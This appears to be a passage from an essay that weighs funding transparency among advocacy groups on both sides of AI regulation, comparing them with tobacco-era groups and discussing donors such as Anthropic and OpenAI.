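No single test settles the matter. The National Smokers Alliance defied its funders over John McCain but closed within two years of losing Philip Morris's money. The ACLU fails the first test because it did not tell its members about its tobacco grants, but it easily passes the fourth.

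Among the groups opposed to strong AI regulation, the Connected Commerce Council's membership list fails the last test badly. Build American AI fails the first test when it pays influencers who don't disclose the payment. Leading the Future does better because its largest donors are public, although the money that came through new Delaware companies raises doubt. OpenAI's parents' coalition named its sponsor in a state filing, but people it approached said they had not known who the sponsor was.

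Supporters of regulation should face the same questions. Campaign Legal Center's total of more than $180 million in political giving before the midterms combines donations from OpenAI, Anthropic and several individuals. Public First depends heavily on Anthropic and its chief executive, and a voter who saw one of its advertisements might not have known that. It is unclear whether Public First's network could survive without them or would publicly oppose Anthropic on an important bill.

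One encouraging sign is that Alex Bores is among the critics of Anthropic's leaked draft whom Hashim links to, even though Public First had spent about $15 million supporting Bores's campaign four months earlier. Bores had already lost, so he had less reason to be careful, but his criticism shows that the money did not buy his agreement with Anthropic.

The Guardrails Alliance could show how broad its support is by publishing its number of donors and the share of its money that came from the ten largest. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did so openly, giving their names and employers. Some may have signed partly because their chief executive had, or because they own shares in a company that the eventual rules could help.
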